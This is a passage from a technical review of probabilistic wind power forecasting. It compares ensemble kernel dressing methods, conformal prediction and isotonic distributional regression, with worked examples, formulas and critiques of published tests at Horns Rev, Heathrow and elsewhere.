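If the average of 16 members has a root-mean-square error of 0.12 and the members have a standard deviation of 0.08, $q$ is 0.0144 − 0.0068 = 0.0076, which gives the kernel a standard deviation of about 0.087 without a search for the best member.

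Wang tested both methods on a 16-member ensemble of wind forecasts for 14 sites in the eastern United States, about 5 km up, training on the summer of 1999 and testing on the summer of 2001. Wang checked reliability with a rank histogram, which counts where the outcome falls among the sorted members and, like the PIT histogram, is flat for a reliable ensemble. The variance rule gave a nearly flat histogram at every lead time from one to ten days. Best-member dressing gave distributions that were too wide at all lead times when Wang identified the best member from winds around the globe over ten days. When Wang identified it from only the 14 sites and one lead time, the distributions were too wide on days 1–2 and too narrow on days 8–10.

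The global version failed even though it used many variables, as Roulston and Smith recommend. With so many variables, all the members were about equally far from the outcome, and the best member's error variance was only 10% smaller than the worst's. The archived errors were therefore almost as large as an ordinary member's, which brought back the double counting.

The gain was smaller on the Brier score, a proper score for category probabilities. The variance rule clearly beat the raw ensemble from day four, but the two best-member versions that used only the 14 sites were statistically indistinguishable from it. Some of the gain over the raw ensemble came from having 512 dressed members instead of 16.

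Wang's rule applies to several variables together, where $q$ becomes a matrix of variances and covariances. It can therefore reproduce errors that persist from one day to the next, which matters when forecasting totals over several days. For three-day sums of how far Boston's temperature exceeded 65°F, which traders use in weather contracts, the rule gave a flat rank histogram, while best-member dressing gave totals with too little spread. This evidence comes from only one summer at one place.

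Fortin and Favre, in *Taking into Account the Rank of a Member Within the Ensemble*, raise two further objections. First, if the raw ensemble is already too wide, $q$ is negative. A kernel can't have a negative variance, so the rule can only leave the ensemble as it is. Second, a distribution can have the right variance but the wrong tails. They simulated outcomes with a kurtosis of 5. (Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and higher values mean heavier tails.) When they rescaled the best-member errors to give the right variance, the forecasts had a kurtosis far above 5, so the method exaggerated the chance of extreme events.

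The rescaled errors seem to cause those tails, rather than the variance rule itself. In a similar simulation where the ensemble always had 30% of the true variance, a normal kernel of fixed width, like Wang's, would give a kurtosis of about 3.2, and the forecasts would understate extremes.

Fortin and Favre's own remedy is to give each rank in the ensemble its own error archive and weight. When an ensemble has too little spread, the outcome often falls outside it, so the lowest and highest members are best more often than those in the middle and need wider errors. This method corrected the variance in both directions and kept the tails closer to the truth, but it needs an archive in which every rank has been best many times, which is hard to get with 51 members.

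### Why an ordinary kernel always widens the ensemble

The trouble with ensembles that are too wide follows from the formula for kernel dressing. In the general version that Bröcker and Smith use, the density built from $d$ members $x_1,\dots,x_d$ is

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{d\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{d}K\!\left(\frac{y-a x_i-\omega}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $a$ stretches or shrinks the ensemble, $\omega$ shifts it and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. One way to draw a value from this density is to pick a member $I$ at random and add a random amount from its kernel, so that $Y=a x_I+\omega+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ has mean zero and variance one and does not depend on $I$. If the members have mean $m$ and variance $v$ (with divisor $d$), then

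$$E[Y]=\omega+a\,m,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[Y]=a^2v+\sigma^2.$$

Standard dressing sets $a=1$, so, as in the first worked example, the variance is $v+\sigma^2$, which is larger than $v$ every day. Dressing can therefore repair an ensemble with too little spread, which is the usual fault, but it makes one with too much spread worse. Even an ensemble that is too narrow on average will be too wide on some days, and standard dressing can't narrow it on those days.

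Their affine kernel dressing lets $a$ differ from 1 and makes the shift and the bandwidth depend on the ensemble:

$$\omega=r_1+r_2m,\qquad \sigma^2=h^2\left(s_1+s_2\,a^2v\right).$$

The constant $h=0.5\,(4/3d)^{1/5}$ comes from a rule of thumb for kernel density estimates, and is about 0.24 for 51 members. Putting these into the two results above gives

$$E[Y]=r_1+(a+r_2)\,m,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[Y]=h^2s_1+a^2\left(1+h^2s_2\right)v.$$

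The mean and the variance now have separate slopes, so the forecaster can correct one without changing the other. If the five outcomes of the earlier worked example are treated as ensemble members, with $a=0.5$ and $r_2=0.5$, the members at 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 move halfway towards their mean, to 0.33, 0.38, 0.405, 0.43 and 0.505. Placing a kernel of standard deviation 0.05 on each member gives a total standard deviation of 0.076, compared with 0.116 for the raw ensemble, and leaves the mean unchanged.

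Bröcker and Smith choose all five parameters and the weight on climatology together by minimising the log score over past forecasts. They do not identify the best member or assume that the outcome comes from the same distribution as the members.

### Heathrow, Heligoland and the Lorenz system

They tested the method on noon temperatures at Heathrow and at Heligoland, an island in the German Bight, using ECMWF's 51-member ensemble from 2001 to 2005 at lead times of one to ten days. They built the climatology from 1981–2000 observations within 20 days of the date. They fitted the parameters on nine-tenths of the data and scored them on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times.

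At Heathrow, affine dressing beat climatology at every lead time. It also beat standard dressing, substantially at lead times up to five days and less clearly after that. It was clearly better than a single normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation depended on those of the ensemble, only beyond three days. Results at Heligoland were similar, but affine dressing had a larger lead over the normal distribution. The comparison with the normal distribution slightly favors the kernel methods, because they all included a small share of climatology to guard against very poor log scores and the normal distribution did not.

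The fitted variances are more revealing than the scores. For Heathrow five days ahead, the affine method gave a forecast variance, in squared degrees, of $1.93+0.53v$. A simplified form of Bayesian model averaging, in which the mean and variance slopes are tied together, gave $0.17+1.0v$. The two agree when $v$ is 3.74, almost exactly its average, so their forecasts are about equally wide on an average day. When the members are close together, with $v=1$, the affine method gives a variance of 2.46 and the tied method 1.17. When they are far apart, with $v=8$, the variances are 6.17 and 8.17 respectively.

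The affine version scored better, so the ensemble's spread helped distinguish uncertain days from settled ones, but only about half of each day's departure from the average variance should be trusted. A forecaster who takes the spread at face value will be overconfident on quiet days and too cautious on turbulent ones, which is a milder form of the error that ensembles are meant to correct.

The 1963 Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations, provided a test with plenty of data. Its 50-member ensembles were already reliable, so the fitted $a$ was close to 1 at short lead times, and affine and standard dressing scored about the same. Both beat the single normal distribution at longer lead times, where the members had spread into shapes it cannot represent. Affine dressing thus brings little benefit when the ensemble is good, but real weather ensembles are rarely this reliable.

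### With one member, the width comes from past errors alone

Setting $d=1$ in the formula gives a single kernel around a shifted and rescaled point forecast. One member has no spread, so $v=0$ and the variance is simply

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y]=\sigma^2=h^2s_1.$$

The forecaster has to estimate this constant from past errors. Standard dressing, as Bröcker and Smith define it, has $s_1=0$, so its bandwidth is proportional to the spread. A single member has zero spread, so the forecast density would collapse to a spike.

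The other two methods reduce in the same way when the ensemble has one member. That member is always the best member, so Roulston and Smith's archive becomes the ordinary archive of forecast errors. In Wang and Bishop's rule, the subtracted term disappears and $q$ is the mean squared error of the forecast. Dressing a point forecast is therefore a special case of dressing an ensemble.

### Kernels that depend on the power level

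For wind power, the errors of a single member also depend on where it lies on the power curve. Pinson and Madsen (2009), in *Ensemble-based Probabilistic Forecasting at Horns Rev*, combine that dependence with a 75-member ensemble from versions of a weather model that treat the physics differently. Horns Rev is a 160 MW offshore farm off the west coast of Jutland.

The method first converts each member's wind speed into power, using a curve estimated from past data for each lead time. Ordinary least squares treats the forecast wind speed as exact, so it would flatten the curve and bring the members' power forecasts closer together. The method therefore fits the curve by minimising the perpendicular distances from the data points to it.

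Each member, at power level $\hat y_j$, then gets a Gaussian kernel centred on it with standard deviation

$$\sigma_j=\tau_0+\tau_1\,\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j).$$

The product $\hat y(1-\hat y)$ is zero at zero output and at full power, and peaks at 0.25 at half power. With the starting values $\tau_0=0.1$ and $\tau_1=0.7$, the kernel has a standard deviation of 0.275 at half power and 0.1 at either end. All members have equal weight and share the same two parameters, so each lead time requires only two estimates, whether the ensemble has 75 members or 5.

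On the Monday of the opening example, with every member at 0.50, these values give a predictive standard deviation of 0.275. On Thursday the kernels at 0.10 and 0.90 are narrower, each with a standard deviation of 0.163, but the gap between the two groups of members raises the predictive standard deviation to 0.43.

### How the two parameters follow the data

Pinson and Madsen update the parameters each time a new measurement arrives. They maximise the likelihood of past outcomes, which is the same as minimising the log score. They use a forgetting factor of 0.995, so the estimates rest on about 200 effective cases, or a little over eight days of hourly forecasts. That is a short record, but perhaps long enough to estimate two parameters.

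The update needs the slope of the log-likelihood. Let $u$ be the density issued at the outcome $y$, the average of the $m$ kernel heights $f_j$ there, and let $z_j=(y-\hat y_j)/\sigma_j$. Differentiating a Gaussian kernel with respect to its standard deviation gives

$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial\sigma_j}=\frac{f_j}{\sigma_j}\left(z_j^2-1\right).$$

Since $\partial\sigma_j/\partial\tau_0=1$ and $\partial\sigma_j/\partial\tau_1=\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$, the slopes are

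$$\frac{\partial\ln u}{\partial\tau_0}=\sum_j p_j\,\frac{z_j^2-1}{\sigma_j},\qquad
\frac{\partial\ln u}{\partial\tau_1}=\sum_j p_j\,\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\,\frac{z_j^2-1}{\sigma_j},\qquad p_j=\frac{f_j}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

The weight $p_j$ is member $j$'s share of the density at the outcome. Members near the outcome dominate, so the method learns the width mostly from their errors. This is a gradual version of the best-member idea, and it avoids double counting for the same reason. (Roulston and Smith's appendix has a similar ratio, as the probability that a given member is the right one.)

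Suppose two members forecast 0.35 and 0.70, and the farm produces 0.30. With the starting values, the nearer member gets 78% of the weight and the slope for $\tau_0$ is −1.4, so the kernels should become narrower. If both members' errors counted equally, the slope would be +1.4 and the kernels would widen to cover the farther member's error, even though the nearer member's forecast was close.

To keep both parameters positive and below chosen maxima ($T_0=0.5$ and $T_1=2$), the method works with $\eta_i=\ln[\tau_i/(T_i-\tau_i)]$, which can take any value. The chain rule adds a factor to each slope:

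$$\frac{d\tau_i}{d\eta_i}=\tau_i\left(1-\frac{\tau_i}{T_i}\right).$$

Calling the resulting pair of slopes $\mathbf h_t$, each step is

$$\mathbf R_t=0.995\,\mathbf R_{t-1}+0.005\,\mathbf h_t\mathbf h_t^{\top},\qquad
\boldsymbol\eta_t=\boldsymbol\eta_{t-1}+0.005\,\mathbf R_t^{-1}\mathbf h_t.$$

The matrix $\mathbf R_t$ measures how sharply the recent data pin the parameters down, so a single surprise moves well-determined parameters less.

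Anyone programming the method should use these derivatives rather than the published ones, which use $\eta_i(1-\eta_i)$ as the chain-rule factor, apparently by mistake. At the starting values, this factor is −3.3 for $\tau_0$ and −1.0 for $\tau_1$, whereas the correct values are 0.08 and 0.455. The reversed signs would make each update move the parameters away from the better fit. The published inverse transformation also omits the maximum $T_i$. The test results are good enough to suggest that the program used for the article does not contain these mistakes.

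### The test at Horns Rev

The data ran from February 2005 to January 2006 and gave 8,200 hourly forecast series for up to 43 hours ahead. Pinson and Madsen used the first 1,000 to set up the power curve and the next 1,500 to choose the forgetting factor, which left 5,700 for evaluation. The weather model produced new forecasts only every six hours, so the 5,700 series contain at most about 950 different weather forecasts.

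The raw ensemble was far too narrow. At 12 and 24 hours ahead, some of its quantiles missed their nominal proportions by up to 25 percentage points, with the low quantiles too high and the high ones too low. Dressing brought the observed proportions much closer to nominal, though the upper quantiles remained slightly too low, which Pinson and Madsen suspect is due to the Gaussian shape of the kernels.

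The log score was better than climatology's at every lead time. It was roughly steady for the first ten hours and then worsened. Climatology was a weak baseline, though, because it scored only slightly better than a uniform density, which treats every output between zero and capacity as equally likely.

Pinson and Madsen left the Gaussian kernels untruncated, saying that the forecasts rarely gave any probability to outputs below zero or above capacity, and then very little. That is hard to reconcile with their kernel rule. With the starting parameter values, a member at 0.05 puts 35% of its probability below zero and a member at 0.20 puts 17% there. Reducing $\tau_0$ to 0.01 would cut the 35% to 12%, but a member at exactly zero would still have half its probability below zero. A windy offshore site may seldom have all its members near zero, and the fitted widths may have been much smaller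 than the starting ones, but Pinson and Madsen do not give the fitted values.

The pooled reliability diagrams could hide the problem. If all members were zero in one forecast in ten, the 25% quantile of those forecasts would be negative and no outcome could fall below it, but the observed proportion across all forecasts would drop by only 2.5 percentage points.

The test also lacks the most important comparison for the argument, because Pinson and Madsen did not run a purely statistical method, such as adapted resampling or quantile regression, on the same data. They call it an open question whether ensembles give better wind power distributions than such methods. The dressed ensemble beat climatology, which shows that it contains useful information about the day's wind, but a dressed point forecast also contains some of that information.

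## The case for methods that are calibrated by construction

The evidence for every method so far is that the observed proportions were close to the nominal ones in tests at Klim, Horns Rev or Heathrow. Those results do not prove that the method will be calibrated next season. Supporters of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999, want a proof that the intervals will contain the outcome at the stated rate, whatever model produced the point forecast. The simplest such method adds a small correction to Williams and Goodman's dressing.

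### Taking the right error from a sorted list

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the recipe, called split conformal prediction. The forecaster fits a point forecasting model on one part of the archive, uses it to forecast the $n$ cases in the other part, and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the interval is the new forecast plus or minus the $k$-th smallest error, where

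$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and 90% coverage, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.18, a forecast of 0.40 gets the interval from 0.22 to 0.58.

This works if the 99 errors and tomorrow's error are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 errors could have arrived is equally likely. Tomorrow's error then has a 1% chance of holding each rank from smallest to largest. The interval contains the outcome whenever tomorrow's error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. A poor model has large errors, so its intervals are wide, but they have the same coverage.

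The correction is the $+1$, and it matters for small archives. With the five errors from the first worked example, a 90% interval would need the sixth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the rule returns an interval of infinite length. For an 80% interval, the rule uses the largest error, 0.20, and the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.60. Plain dressing gave 0.25 to 0.60 at both levels.

The correction hardly matters with the 300 errors of adapted resampling. Under exchangeability, the interval from the 15th to the 285th sorted error contains the next error 89.7% of the time, and extending it to the 286th raises this to 90.03%.

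An interval that extends equally far on both sides of the forecast fits skewed errors poorly, so the forecaster can also rank the signed errors and treat each tail separately. *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (Allen, Pescara and Ziegel, 2025) extends this idea to the whole distribution. Dressing the forecast with all $n$ errors gives a cumulative distribution. If one more error of unknown value is added, the cumulative probability at any output is still known to within $1/(n+1)$. The resulting band is certain to contain a distribution that is calibrated in the sense that its PIT histogram is flat. The paper shows that in the split setting conformal prediction produces the same band.

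### Errors that drift or cluster

Forecast errors are rarely exchangeable. For example, if errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation 20% larger in winter than in summer, 90% intervals built from summer errors cover about 83% of winter outcomes, because winter errors tend to rank high in absolute size among the summer errors.

Autocorrelation also breaks the argument, because the next error probably resembles the last few, so the order of the errors carries information. Lee and Scholtes's result for long archives without drift still holds, but the exact guarantee for a finite archive does not.

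### Average coverage, and the price of more

Even when errors are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose 95% intervals contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. Wind power intervals of constant width have the same fault.

A forecaster would prefer 90% coverage for every value of the conditions $x$. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that if $x$ varies continuously, any method that guarantees this for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every $x$. No past case had exactly today's forecast of, say, 0.4137, so we cannot rule out from the archive that outcomes at that value behave quite differently from outcomes at 0.41 and 0.42. Kernel methods avoid the problem by assuming that nearby conditions have similar errors.

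Barber and colleagues consider the weaker requirement of 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A forecaster can meet it by issuing 99% intervals for every case. At most 1% of outcomes then fall outside their intervals, and even if all of these were in one group containing a tenth of the cases, that group's miss rate would be at most 10%. For normal errors, these intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions.

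That result concerns every possible group, including ones no user would care about. A forecaster can instead choose the groups in advance, for instance five ranges of predicted power, and run split conformal prediction separately in each. This gives the stated coverage in each range, provided the errors within it are exchangeable. Adapted resampling does nearly the same thing, except that its ranges overlap.

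### Kernel weights on recent errors

A forecaster who accepts the smoothness assumption can go back to kernel weights. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2024) does this with a method called KOWCPI, which takes any point forecast and conditions the next error on the last $w$ errors. It treats each run of $w$ consecutive past errors as a case whose outcome is the error that followed. Runs that resemble the most recent one get the most weight.

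The weights are an adjusted form of the Nadaraya–Watson weights. Ordinary weights can be lopsided, because the past cases near today's conditions may lie mostly on one side. KOWCPI multiplies each kernel weight by a factor $p_i$, choosing the factors to maximise $\sum_i\log p_i$ subject to

$$\sum_i p_i=1,\qquad \sum_i p_i\,(x_i-x)\,K\!\left(\frac{x_i-x}{h}\right)=0.$$

The second condition makes the weighted average of the past conditions equal today's. In the earlier example with four past cases, the adjustment changes the weights from 15.5%, 42.2%, 42.2% and 0.1% to 10.5%, 29.3%, 60.1% and 0.1%, which raises the weighted average of the past forecasts from 0.28 to today's 0.30.

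KOWCPI then computes the error quantiles from the weighted list and picks the narrowest interval that contains 90% of the weight. This interval might run from the 2% to the 92% quantile, so a wind producer who needs a particular quantile cannot simply use an endpoint of the interval.

Lee and colleagues replace exchangeability with other assumptions. The errors must be stationary, so that their behaviour does not drift, and strongly mixing, which means that the dependence between distant errors fades fast enough. The distribution of the next error must also change smoothly with the recent ones, and the bandwidth must shrink as the archive grows, though not too quickly. Under these assumptions, coverage given the conditions converges to the target. Apart from a term for the largest single weight, the gap is of order

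$$h^2+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,h^{w}}}.$$

The first part of the gap comes from using dissimilar cases, and the second from having few similar ones. With the best bandwidth, both shrink like $n^{-2/(w+4)}$, so halving the gap takes about 6 times as much data if $w=1$ and 128 times as much if $w=10$.

This guarantee holds only for very long archives, like the ones statisticians already had for kernel regression, and no longer for 99 errors. Lee and colleagues state it for coverage given all the predictors behind the point forecast, but their quantiles depend only on recent errors. For wind power, the result would extend to each power level only if the recent errors already contained all the information the power level gives about the next error, which is unlikely.

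The tests used three series, with a small random forest as the point forecaster and a 90% target. The table also includes unadjusted Nadaraya–Watson weights and SPCI, an earlier method that applies quantile regression to past errors.

| Method | Electricity: coverage | Width | Wind speed: coverage | Width | Solar: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOWCPI | 90% | 0.22 | 91% | 2.41 | 90% | 48.8 |
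| Unadjusted weights | 89% | 0.31 | 95% | 3.58 | 41% | 20.1 |
| SPCI | 90% | 0.29 | 94% | 2.61 | 92% | 84.2 |
| Split conformal | 87% | 0.30 | 86% | 8.20 | 89% | 142.0 |

Split conformal prediction fell short of the target coverage on all three series. KOWCPI reached the target with much narrower intervals, though without the adjustment its weights failed badly on solar radiation.

The wind result is weak evidence, however. The series has one reading every 15 minutes for a single week, and only the last fifth, about 134 readings or a day and a half of weather, was used for testing. Part of the large gain on solar radiation may come from the difference between day and night, which a forecaster could also capture by conditioning on the hour. The forecasts were also for one step ahead, so the latest error was always available and got the heaviest weight. A producer bidding for noon tomorrow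 does not yet know the errors of this afternoon's forecasts, so recent errors would help less.

### Pooling cases instead of choosing a bandwidth

*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the smoothness assumption with a single assumption about order, that a higher forecast goes with a stochastically higher outcome. This means that the chance of exceeding any given threshold does not fall as the forecast rises. The method uses past outcomes instead of past errors and has no bandwidth, ranges or other settings.

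The four past cases from the kernel example show how it works. Their forecasts were 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.65, and their outcomes were 0.10, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.85. For each threshold, a case gets a 1 if its outcome was at or below the threshold and a 0 otherwise. These values must never rise as the forecast increases. Wherever they do, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm averages neighbouring values until the rise disappears.

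| Threshold | Forecast 0.15 | Forecast 0.25 | Forecast 0.35 | Forecast 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0, pooled to ½ | 1, pooled to ½ | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is now a cumulative distribution. The two middle forecasts have the same distribution, with half the probability on 0.25 and half on 0.30. Today's forecast of 0.30 lies between those two forecasts, so it gets the same distribution. When the columns on either side of a forecast differ, the method interpolates between them.

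EasyUQ is a special case of the method in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, where Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) prove that the fitted distributions have the lowest average CRPS on the archive of any set of distributions that respects the order. The same distributions also have the best score for every quantile, so the forecaster need not tune each quantile separately, as Taylor and Jeon did, and the quantiles cannot cross. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting also prove that the distributions are calibrated on the archive, so among the archived cases given a 50% chance of staying below a threshold, half did.

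That calibration holds only on the data used for fitting. In the example, the method assigns probability 1 to an output of 0.10 when the forecast is 0.15, because that was the output in the only such case in the archive. With thousands of cases, the problem is confined to the extremes, where few neighbours are available for pooling. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) fits EasyUQ to the evaluation period to compare weather models. Its scores therefore measure how well each model could have done with the best dressing in hindsight, which was not available when the forecasts were issued.

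The order assumption seems reasonable for wind power, even though the spread of outcomes changes with the forecast. Two normal distributions with different spreads always violate it somewhere, because their cumulative curves cross, but the crossing can fall outside the physical range. With a standard deviation of 0.05 around a forecast of 0.20 and 0.12 around 0.50, for example, the curves cross at −0.014, which is below zero output. Storms are the exception, because near the wind speed at which turbines shut down, a higher forecast may go with a greater chance of no output.

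Walz and colleagues compared EasyUQ with a conformal method that puts a distribution of almost constant shape around a straight-line fit to the forecast. On nearly three million temperature forecasts the two were practically equal. Three days ahead, the CRPS was 0.736 K for EasyUQ and 0.731 K for the conformal method, compared with 0.998 K for the undressed forecast. On daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport, one day ahead, EasyUQ scored 0.732 mm and the conformal method 0.886 mm, or 0.850 mm after they reassigned the probability of negative rainfall to zero rainfall. Wind power, which also has skewed outcomes and many zeros, probably resembles rainfall more than temperature.

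Smooth EasyUQ places a kernel on each past outcome, as the conditional kernel density does, but takes the weights from pooling. It uses a Student-t kernel, which can have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and chooses the kernel's shape and bandwidth by the log score. To save time, the method fits the weights once and leaves out each archived case's own outcome when scoring that case. Smoothing preserves the order of the distributions but not their exact calibration on the archive. It also worsened the rainfall score, from 0.732 to 0.760 mm, by spreading probability below zero.

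Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, extend in-sample calibration to new cases. They refit the method with the new case included, once for each possible outcome, and take the band that encloses all the resulting distributions. If the cases are exchangeable, the band contains a distribution that is calibrated given the forecast issued, a stronger property than average coverage. This guarantee is possible because it is conditional only on the issued distribution, not on every detail of the day's circumstances.

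The band is useful only if it is thin. The proven upper limit on its expected thickness is $14n^{-1/6}$, which is uninformative until $n$ exceeds 7.5 million, because the thickness can never be more than 1. For lengths of stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units, the thickness was generally close to zero, though in 54 of 77,312 test cases it was 1, leaving the distribution undetermined. The intervals had the right coverage for both short and long predicted stays, whereas conformal intervals of constant shape covered too many short stays and too few long ones. For temperatures at 35 European stations, where the errors hardly depended on the forecast, the stronger guarantee brought no benefit and made the intervals slightly wider.

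### Correcting the width as outcomes arrive

Another branch of conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability and instead adjusts the intervals after every outcome. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, apply this approach to three ensemble models: GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which are machine-learned, and NeuralGCM, which combines machine learning with physical equations.

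The method takes the ensemble's 5% and 95% quantiles and moves each outwards by an amount $c_t$, or inwards if $c_t$ is negative. When the outcome is known, after a lead time of $\tau$ steps, it updates the amount:

$$c_{t+\tau}=c_{t+\tau-1}+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$, a miss raises $c_t$ by $0.9\eta$ and a hit lowers it by $0.1\eta$, so the amount is stable only if there are nine hits for every miss. For a point forecast, both quantiles equal the forecast and $c_t$ is half the width of the interval.

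Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{c_{T+\tau}-c_\tau}{\eta T}.$$

If the outcomes are bounded, $c_t$ is bounded too, and the last term shrinks towards zero however the errors behave. Asch and colleagues show that its absolute value is at most $(b+\tau\eta)/(\eta T)$, where $b$ is the width of the range of possible outcomes. This limit is loose. For wind power, with $b=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and a delay of five days, it guarantees only that the miss rate over three years of daily forecasts is within about 10 percentage points of the target. Raising $\eta$ to 0.1 tightens that to 1.4 points, but each miss would then widen the interval by 0.09 of capacity on each side.

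Actual convergence was much faster. Asch and colleagues used 2021 for calibration and 2022–2024 for testing, with a separate correction for each location, lead time and variable. They adjusted the quantile level instead of the temperature or rainfall, so that one step size suited every climate. Coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days and within 0.1 points after about a month. Those must be averages over many locations, since a few days of forecasts at one place are too few to measure coverage that precisely. The raw ensembles had mostly been too narrow. The corrected ones lay almost on the diagonal of the reliability diagram at lead times from 1 to 15 days, closer than a standard statistical correction fitted to the latest 30 days.

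The guarantee does not extend to extremes, which Asch and colleagues define as outcomes above the 95th percentile for the place and date. Coverage on those days was worse than average for every raw ensemble. The correction improved coverage for temperature but only marginally for rainfall. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable when days are selected by their outcome.

### Whether wide intervals buy the guarantee

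Coverage is easy to achieve if width does not matter. A forecaster who issued the range from zero to full power on nine days out of ten, and an empty interval on the tenth, would achieve exactly 90% coverage but provide no useful information. The update rule above would also eventually bring a very poor forecast to 90% coverage, with very wide intervals.

Guaranteeing average coverage barely widens the intervals, because it moves the quantile by only about one place in the sorted list. Barber and colleagues cite a proof by Lei and others that, in some settings, split conformal intervals become as narrow as the best possible ones as the archive grows. Requiring coverage in every group without assumptions, however, makes intervals useless. Between these two extremes, width depends on the point forecast and on the conditions, as it does for any dressed forecast. KOWCPI's intervals were narrower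 than those of split conformal prediction on all three series and had better coverage.

For the weather ensembles, Asch and colleagues answer the objection with the CRPS, which stayed almost the same but would have worsened if the correction had widened the intervals needlessly. The ratio of the ensemble's spread to its error, which should be 1, generally improved. But the nearly unchanged CRPS also means that users who care equally about all quantiles gained little from the better coverage. It mainly helps users who need a stated coverage rate to hold, such as an operator setting reserves at the 2.5% and 97.5% levels, and even for them the rate holds only as an average over time.

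## Which conditions to use, and how finely to divide them

Every way of dressing a point forecast depends on a definition of "similar conditions". Adapted resampling uses ranges of predicted power, kernel methods use a bandwidth, and conformal methods can use groups that the forecaster picks in advance. A broad definition gives plenty of errors, but many come from days unlike today. Narrowing it leaves errors that resemble today's, but only a few of them, and some will be old.

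### Predicted power

For wind, the case for conditioning on predicted power is physical. Let $g(v)$ be the power curve, the share of capacity that a farm produces at wind speed $v$. If the forecast wind speed is $\hat v$ and the actual speed is $\hat v+\delta$, the error in power is

$$e=g(\hat v+\delta)-g(\hat v)\approx g'(\hat v)\,\delta,$$

where $g'$ is the slope of the curve. Suppose the wind forecast is 1.5 m/s too low. In the steep middle of the curve, where output rises by 0.12 of capacity for each extra m/s, the power error is 0.18. Near the top or bottom, where the slope might be 0.01, it is 0.015. The weather forecast was equally wrong both times, but one power error is twelve times the other.

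The slope explains the size of the errors but not their skew, which comes from the bend in the curve. Take a farm whose output rises smoothly from zero at 3 m/s to full power at 16 m/s, following

$$g(v)=\tfrac12\left[1-\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(v-3)}{13}\right)\right].$$

Its steepest slope is 0.12 per m/s. If the wind turns out 1.5 m/s lower or higher than forecast, the power errors are:

| Forecast wind speed | Predicted power | Error if the wind is lower | Error if the wind is higher |
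|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.06 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| 9.5 m/s | 0.50 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| 14 m/s | 0.94 | −0.11 | +0.05 |

On a calm day, output can fall only a little below the forecast but can rise far above it, and the reverse holds near full power. The bend in the power curve also shifts the average error. At 5 m/s the two errors average +0.03, so a forecaster who reads the power off the curve will forecast too low on calm days, even with an unbiased wind forecast.

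The bias and skew of wind power forecast errors vary with the forecast itself. In *An effective method for modeling wind power forecast uncertainty*, Mauch, Apt and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts for the Texas grid in 2009 and 2010 with estimates of what the wind farms would have produced without curtailment. The average error was under 1% of capacity, but output averaged above the forecast when the forecast was low and below it when the forecast was high. Errors had a long upper tail for forecasts of 5–6% of capacity and a long lower tail for forecasts of 80–81%. The same bias appeared in the Midwest, and earlier studies had found it in California and Germany. Mauch and colleagues also describe a 2005 paper in which Matthias Lange used the power curve to convert wind-speed errors into power errors. The resulting errors were symmetric for medium forecasts and skewed at both ends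 of the range.

When pooled, Lange's power errors were also more sharply peaked than the wind-speed errors. Stathopoulos and colleagues found the same on Crete, where the wind-speed errors were roughly normal but most power errors lay within 20% of capacity. Pooling alone can produce such a peak. If half the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.03 and half are normal with a standard deviation of 0.12, the pooled errors have a kurtosis of 5.3, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Bludszuweit, Dominguez-Navarro and Llombart (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Wind Power Forecast Error*, were right to reject the normal distribution and propose a beta distribution instead, but finding a better shape for the pooled errors solves only part of the problem. Even a perfect fit would be too wide on calm days and too narrow on days of medium output.

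Stathopoulos and colleagues, by contrast, inferred that uncertainty was greater at 0–20% and 90–100% of capacity because most of their errors occurred there. That is doubtful, because the number of errors at each level mostly reflects how often a farm runs at that level. The spread of the errors within each range would be a better guide.

The slope of the power curve also suggests how finely to divide the scale. On the illustrative curve, the slope at predicted power $p$ is $0.24\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is 0.034 at $p = 0.02$ and 0.097 at $p = 0.20$, but it varies by only a quarter between 0.20 and 0.80. The five equal ranges at Klim therefore mix very different errors in the lowest range and separate fairly similar ones in the middle. A forecaster could widen the middle ranges, but a single range from 0.20 to 0.80 would be too wide, because the skew of the errors reverses within it.

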